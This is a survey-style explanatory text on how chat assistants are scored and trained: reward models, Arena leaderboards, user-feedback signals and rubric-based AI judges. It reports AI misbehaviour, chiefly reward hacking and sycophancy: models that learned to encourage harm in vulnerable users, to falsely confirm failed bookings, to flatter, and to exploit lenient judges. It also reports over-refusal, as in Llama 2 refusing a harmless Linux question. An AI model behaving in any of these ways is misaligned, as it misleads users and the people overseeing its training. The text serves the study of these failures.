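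A reward model's agreement with raters and the quality of the assistant trained on it can differ because they are measured on different data and average over different things. Suppose one reward model agrees with raters 75% of the time but gives extra credit for cautious phrases, and another agrees 70% of the time but makes its errors at random. The first scores higher, but an assistant trained on it may turn out worse, because training can exploit a consistent error far more easily than a random one. Lambert and Calandra think something like this explains why some assistants became wordy and evasive. Their best-known example is Meta's chat model Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, that is, how to stop a program.

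One response is to fit the assistant directly to the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does. This removes the separate reward model, and with it the mismatch between that model and the assistant. But the comparisons may still differ from what the evaluations measure or what users want.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no experiments, but a recent experiment with real votes fits its argument. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base. People compared the models in blind votes, and each agent then got the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. In a second round of voting, eight of the ten models had moved up relative to a fixed reference model, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Their scores on ability benchmarks barely changed, and those changes had no clear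 relationship with the changes in votes (the correlation was −0.19, though ten models are too few to say much). The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and one model's score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a safety test.

The model that gained the most went from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

### Length, formatting and style control

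In the first round of that study, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. People may like long answers, or better models may simply write more. Style control is an attempt to separate the two, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena does it. They add style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

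Here $z$ describes how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The fit estimates the weights $\gamma$ together with the models' scores. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

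In the second round of RSI Arena, the weight for length was 0.394 per standard deviation of the difference in length. If two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation should win about 60% of the votes, as if it led by 68 points. Style control removes that lead from its score. In the first round, the weight was only 0.169, with a margin of error that included zero, because the fit attributed more of the longer answers' success to lists, bold text and the models themselves. With only 795 votes, the fit can't separate these influences precisely.

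When Arena introduced style control in 2024, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. According to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two more corrections in May 2026, for votes that people cast partway through an existing chat. These voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns.

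Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better, so their adjustment could count some of that quality as style. The RSI Arena model whose answers grew from 61 tokens to 508 probably also became more useful, since its 172-point gain was measured after adjusting for length.

Reward models pick up the same preferences as voters. *From Lists to Emojis* found a bias towards lists, links, bold text and emojis as well as length, and reports that biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to create a significant bias. An assistant trained with such a reward model learns to write in the favoured style, whereas the same bias in a leaderboard leads it to misjudge some models.

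Friendly conversation is a harder case, because tone is part of what the score should measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the adjustment to emojis and positive sentiment. That makes sense for finding out which model gives the most accurate tax advice. In a chat about a failed interview, adjusting for warmth would discard much of what makes one reply better than another. A book chapter published by Manning defends style more generally, on the grounds that a model that is more fun to talk to gives its users something of value. Someone has to decide which qualities count as style and which as substance for each purpose, since this can't be determined from the votes.

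### Testing many variants in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies were privately testing many versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

This is best-of-$n$ again, applied to whole models instead of replies, and the best score is partly luck, as with any repeated test. If 27 equally good variants each have a 95% margin of error of ±20 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. To check the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between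 them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the higher of two noisy scores causes the bias. The two sides disagree more substantially about the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another, and Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

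New votes remove the luck, but they don't remove a real advantage in pleasing voters. Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies also receive the prompts that people send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, marks this test, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

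Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result permanently and limit the number of private variants. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Companies can still test several variants and get the results privately. If they then release a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This addresses scores that were high by luck, but not models tailored to Arena.

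### How few votes decide the order

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that only about 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena in early May. By the formula, the first would win about 57% of votes against the fiftieth, and neighbouring models would be almost evenly matched.

Small changes in the data can therefore change the order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched 57,477 votes from Arena for the most influential ones. Removing five of those votes, or reversing three, put a different model first. Random changes had hardly any effect, so ordinary voter mistakes are not a serious threat. Making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took, on average, 13 times as many changes. A leaderboard is thus much more reliable for identifying a group of leading models than for identifying the best one.

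Someone with a financial interest could deliberately manipulate the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used public Arena data to simulate dishonest voting, a skewed choice of prompts and the entry of extra models. Each method could move some models up by 15 to 20 places, and a combination moved one up by as many as 45. The largest shifts needed many votes, up to about a tenth of the data set. Arena has filtered out voters with anomalous patterns since September 2025, but the simulations don't show how well that filter works.

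Adding a model to a comparison can change the other models' Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose three raters rank replies A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are compared, A wins by three votes to two. If C is included and every pair is compared equally often, A wins a total of six votes and B wins seven, so B gets the higher score. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to an equivalence with the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

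### Three raters and no possible score

Disagreement among honest raters can make a consistent score impossible. Suppose three people rank the flattering, curious and practical replies to the failed interview:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Flattering | Curious | Practical |
| Ben | Curious | Practical | Flattering |
| Chloe | Practical | Flattering | Curious |

Ana and Chloe prefer the flattering reply to the curious one. Ana and Ben prefer the curious reply to the practical one, and Ben and Chloe prefer the practical reply to the flattering one. Each contest ends two to one. A score that matched these majorities would need

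$$r_F > r_C > r_P > r_F$$

which is impossible, since $r_F$ can't be greater than itself. None of the three raters is inconsistent. Only the group breaks transitivity, one of the conditions for writing a goal as a single number.

The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts that raters will split evenly between any two of them. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that people find the replies equally good, although each rater has a clear favourite.

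### Averaging over people who want different things

A full cycle needs a fairly even three-way split, so simpler disagreements probably do more damage in practice. Suppose 60% of users like effusive replies and choose them over reserved ones 90% of the time, while the other 40% choose them only 10% of the time. Effusive replies then win

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

or 58% of the votes, which is a lead of 56 points on the Arena scale. Within each group, the lead is about 380 points one way or the other. The average makes a strong disagreement look like a mild preference, and an assistant that maximises the score will be effusive with everybody. If it could tell the groups apart, it could give people the style they choose 90% of the time.

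The votes also don't measure how much each person cares. If six users value an effusive reply 1 point more than a reserved one, and four users value it 5 points less, the effusive reply wins six votes to four but leaves users worse off by 1.4 points on average.

Moondra and colleagues looked for this kind of conflict in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. They found that opposing votes on the same pair of models canceled most of the votes that had a winner, 72% by one of their counts. That figure alone isn't evidence of conflicting groups. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 losing votes cancel 36 of the winning ones, so 72% of the votes cancel. This can happen even if all the voters have the same tastes but see different answers.

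Their results by language are more convincing. When they ranked the models separately for each language, the scores spread out far more than they did for random groups of votes, which suggests that people who write in the same language tend to agree. Grok-4, one of the top five overall, came last of the 52 models among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Five separate rankings represented 96% of the votes reasonably well, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. Moondra and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of rankings instead of one.

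The same idea could work for friendliness, with a few reward models for people who want different things from a conversation. But the developer would need to know which model applies to each user. A user's first message makes their language obvious but usually not whether they like effusive replies, so the assistant would have to ask or work it out from how the user reacts.

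## Scores taken from users' reactions

Companies already collect users' reactions in huge numbers at almost no cost. Unlike a hired rater, the user is the person the assistant is acting on. The assistant can get the same improvement in score by writing a better reply or by changing what the user feels, believes or knows.

Suppose the assistant tells the user who failed the interview that the employer made a mistake. The reply cheers the user up, so they press thumbs-up. A hired rater who reads the same exchange has not failed an interview, and so has less reason to be pleased. The assistant also knows more about the user than about a rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about its rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters generally share.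 A user's own messages may reveal weaknesses particular to that user.

Users also have advantages as judges. They know what they wanted, they find out later whether the advice worked, and, unlike hired raters, they aren't following a developer's instructions.

### What each signal leaves out

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or hearts | Approval of a reply | Users who press nothing, and later effects |
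| Rating after a chat | Satisfaction at the end | Errors the user hasn't noticed |
| Continued use | Whether the user keeps talking or returns | The reason |
| Follow-up messages | Corrections and complaints | Silent satisfaction, and faults the user missed |

Most users never react to a chatbot's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot get a heart. They also found that new users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means that about 31.6% would, so hearts and continued use are related but far from interchangeable.

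Continued use is ambiguous in the same way as XiaoIce's turn count. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes for users. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, a score that counts every extra hour as a success would be wrong about some of these users.

Follow-up messages contain more information but need interpretation. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% gave no clear verdict on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified messages from the same collection and found feedback in about 36% of follow-ups. Their figure is probably higher because they also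 counted messages that refined or clarified a request.

### One robot and three definitions of success

The choice of signal can change what an agent learns. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It stood beside the floor map, gave directions and chatted with visitors. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and give concise or detailed answers, which made six styles. The researchers ran it with three rewards, each worth 1 or 0 per encounter:

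- User rating: the visitor rated the encounter at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- Clean ending: the conversation finished with a goodbye or thanks.
- At least two turns: the robot and the visitor each spoke at least twice.

Three of the researchers watched by camera and decided by majority vote whether a conversation had ended cleanly or reached two turns.

The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling, which tries all the options but favours those that have worked. For a style with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the usual estimate of the success rate is a probability distribution called $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$. Before each encounter, the robot draws a random value from each style's distribution and uses the style with the highest value. Suppose one style has succeeded in three of five trials and another in none of five. Their distributions average 57% and 14%, and the second style gets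 the higher value only about 3% of the time.

There were 480 encounters with the user rating, 480 with the clean ending and 467 with the two-turn reward. With the user rating, the robot chose normal speed and detailed answers half the time, although normal speed with concise answers had the highest success rate, 63.3%. The results for the other rewards were:

| Style | Clean endings | At least two turns |
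|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Normal, concise | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 (60%) |

The contrast is clearest for fast, detailed speech, which kept people talking as well as any other style but never led to a clean ending. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers prevent a clean ending, though detailed answers at normal speed led to one 36% of the time.

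The exact rankings are less certain. The 6-point gap in clean endings between normal and slow concise speech has a margin of error of about ±12 points. Fast, detailed speech failed in all five of its initial trials with that reward, so the robot tried it only three more times. The rewards were also tested on different floors or at different times, so the visitors may have differed. The study is good evidence that reasonable definitions of a successful conversation can favour different behaviour, but weaker evidence about which style is best under each definition. None of the three rewards measured whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

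### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested one of these signals on a much larger scale. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a user would give a heart. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that developers had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from real users.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. Each version received at least a million prompts.

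| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, and in one case said it turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

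The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which users may have liked. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would rise, but more hearts did not mean more helpful replies. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high enough on helpfulness.

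### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the failed-interview example, too, the flattering reply scored higher once the user's mood was given enough weight.

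OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

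The scoring failed in two places. The training reward gave too much weight to immediate approval, and the A/B test then measured much the same thing, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better. OpenAI also overrode its expert testers, who provided a more independent check.

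How much the thumbs reward was to blame is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing that reward alone. Some of the trouble had also started earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

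The same investigation gives continued use a larger role than OpenAI's account does. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes its finding that managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success. Even if return rates were never part of the training reward, choosing between models by return rate favours whatever makes people return.

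### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and add an optional trial phase for some releases. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

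By August 2025, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback, according to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, but it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. People also return to tools that flatter them. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people. A score based on return visits would be highest for these users, whether or not the model was good for them.

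Thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. When there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, approval was still above average for beliefs, but well below average for value judgements and actions. One explanation is that people may regret something they did, but can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. The thumbs apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

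Experiments provide more direct evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, but the same replies made them less inclined to behave prosocially.

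### Learning to single out vulnerable users

The year before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user feedback could have much worse results. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they had it talk to simulated users, then trained it on the users' reactions as predicted by a second language model.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
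|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with a booking | No mention of a failed booking | To say that the booking had worked |
| Advice about a risky action | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model had mostly behaved well, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models in Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

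Realistically, not every user of a therapy-style chat would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made most users sensible and only a few vulnerable. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly.

A small group of vulnerable users can affect training because the model can treat users differently. For example, sensible users might rate an appropriate reply 8 and a harmful one 1, while vulnerable users might rate the appropriate reply 4 and the harmful one 9.

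| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Appropriate with everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users gives the highest average. A developer who watched only that average would see an improvement of about 1%.

The experiment involved no real people. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to reward harm and described them in the model's input as gullible or dependent, though other cues also worked. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and are recognisable, but not how common they are.

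Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training mixture.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to avoid bad feedback more subtly by talking users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

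*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines a related problem, misalignment in models that compete for an audience's approval. One possible remedy is to measure changes in the person as well as the wording of replies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in the US, the UK and India who talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. It records how often the model uses manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, including decisions with real stakes. This could detect harm that a transcript doesn't show. But if only 2% of people are vulnerable, a study of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and its average could easily hide what happened to them.

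### What users can teach a model

Users' reactions are more useful when they identify a fault than when they only express approval. A user who writes "you left out the second question" gives the developer information that a thumbs-down doesn't. Peng et al. and Jin et al. both built training methods on follow-up messages like this.

For WildReward, Peng and colleagues had a language model sort users' follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral level and numbered the others 1 to 4, which left 186,000 labelled replies. Their reward model estimates the probability that a reply's label $y$ is above each level, and its score is

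$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. Unlike scores learned from paired votes, this score can be interpreted without comparing the reply to another one.

Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 labels where the complaint was unjustified, about 0.3% of the data. Changing so few labels had a large effect in tests of the smaller of their two reward models. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that a model should refuse, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where a helpful answer was right.

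The larger WildReward model scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models score accuracy above style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On another common test it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Peng and colleagues then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by picking the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model was used. The largest gains were on two tests marked by AI judges. The researchers did not test the trained model with real users.

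Jin and colleagues use the words of the feedback more directly. In one method, user-guided rewrites, a model revises its reply using the user's next message, and training favours the revision over the original. The model also gets a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. In the other method, user-based rewards, a reward model uses that summary to choose among 64 replies, so this method doesn't need the user to react to those replies.

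An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original replies to real users. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the model trained on user-guided rewrites won 54.9%. A model trained on rewrites made without user feedback won 47.3%, so only about a third of the gain came from the feedback.

People also preferred the new models. Ten participants each judged 50 replies, choosing the model trained on user-guided rewrites over the starting model 72.6% of the time, and the one trained on user-based rewards 74.0% of the time. They were judging replies to other people's messages, so their judgements are closer to a hired rater's than to a user's. The gains also depended on using reward models to filter out poor examples. Without this filtering, user-guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the AI-judged test, compared with 23.4 with it. The method therefore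 supplements conventional reward models rather than replacing them.

Live user feedback works best when people can see whether the agent has succeeded. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent on the reactions of working programmers. It argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted reward hack becomes a bug report. According to daily.dev's summary, one round of this training led users to keep 2.28% more of the agent's edits and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also learned to make invalid requests to its tools, because the company originally discarded those attempts, so they earned no penalty. Friendly conversation produces fewer useful corrections than programming does. Programmers notice when code doesn't run, but a user who has failed an interview is much less likely to complain that a comforting reply was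 untrue.

Some earlier researchers concluded that user feedback was too noisy to help much. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this conclusion was partly due to flawed evaluation. They had models revise faulty replies with and without feedback, then checked whether each revision fixed the fault. In 2,000 cases, they inserted the faults themselves, for example by swapping cause and effect, and another model wrote the feedback. In another 1,000 cases, real users had complained about the replies.

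| Faults and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A strong AI judge often missed the improvement. When the larger model fixed a real complaint only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed reply 34% of the time, compared with 54.6% for inserted faults.

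The results for inserted faults are more reliable than those for real complaints, because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. Another AI judge decided whether each fault had been fixed. Its agreement with human checkers was 0.81 for inserted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, an AI judge that is given only the request and two replies can miss a fault that the user pointed out, and developers who rely on such judges may underestimate how useful users' feedback is.

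## Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that an AI judge uses to score a reply. Each criterion is narrow enough for the judge to mark as met or not met, and the weighted marks add up to a score.

### How a rubric becomes a number

Suppose a developer wants to score how friendly a reply is to the user who failed the interview. "Friendly" is too vague for consistent marking, so the developer writes four criteria:

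| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's disappointment | 3 |
| Gives at least two suggestions for the next interview | 2 |
| Asks the user a question | 1 |
| Blames the employer without evidence | −4 |

The negative weight marks a fault. The judge, which is itself a language model, reads the message, the reply and the criteria. It returns 1 for each criterion that describes the reply and 0 for each that doesn't. Researchers often call a judge in this role a verifier. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives points both for having good qualities and for avoiding faults:

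$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's mark. A short reply that says "I'm sorry, that sounds really disappointing" and asks what happened earns 3 points for the acknowledgement, 1 for the question and 4 for not blaming the employer. Its score is 8/10 = 0.8. If the assistant also advises the user to research the company and sleep well next time, the score rises to 1.0. Neither tip addresses freezing on two questions, and many people would prefer the shorter reply.

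An empty reply scores 0.4, because it doesn't blame the employer. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, avoids this by subtracting points for faults and dividing by the positive points only. The short reply then scores 4/6 = 0.67, the padded one 1.0 and the empty one 0. For any single prompt, each formula is a linear rescaling of the other, so both put the replies in the same order. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so it would also train the model identically with either formula.

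### Training on rubrics instead of a single mark

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics make a better training reward than one overall mark. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data, and used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric gives the most weight to using the formula for the full dose, 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, and to recommending only about 150 at first. It gives less weight to showing the steps and explaining why a partial dose is safer.

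The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula combined the marks. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked best, which suggests that the benefit comes more from telling the judge what matters than from how the marks are combined. Rubrics written for each question worked better than using the same four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every question.

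Compared with training on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would take a score of 20 to about 26. A further experiment, with training and test prompts both drawn from HealthBench, shows where the gain comes from:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
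|---|---|
| One mark, no guidance | 23.9% |
| One mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Rubrics helped weak judges most. With a small Qwen model as the judge, training on rubrics gave a score of 26.7%, compared with 22.0% for training on single marks.

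GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would also have done well on the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud's group, which included Gunjal, later investigated that weakness. A rubric score can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important, and the group wanted to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of medical or science questions and a weak or strong judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the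 same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% of each. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave credit for criteria the answer didn't meet, so the share of its credits that are wrong can be much higher than its overall error rate. Suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the judge misses 7 of these but credits 10 that the answer doesn't meet. The judge is right on 83% of the criteria, yet 10 of the 28 credits it gives (36%) are wrong.

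Training can make this worse because it reinforces undeserved credit as strongly as deserved credit. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

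So late in training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was false. These figures cover only new credits, and the model had still improved overall. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3%, and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the 7-billion-parameter model.

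The panel is a better judge than GPT-4o-mini, but it also makes mistakes. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria per subject, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81 for agreement with them, where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may be the panel's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe all 53,447 rejected credits and sort them into three kinds of error. The examples here apply their categories to the interview.

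| Error | Share | Example of a criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Sympathises and offers to practise | Only sympathises |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that freezing is common | Says "don't be hard on yourself" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Suggests practising answers aloud | Suggests preparing more |

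The judge had explicit instructions to reject a criterion if any required part was missing, so a clearer instruction may not fix the most common error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

AI judges can also give credit for an answer's claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models whose answers included claims of their own correctness. When a judge regraded one set of answers with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each credit, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In one model's training, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks 41.2% of the time, so the rubric score provided no further training signal on those prompts.

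### When the rubric leaves something out

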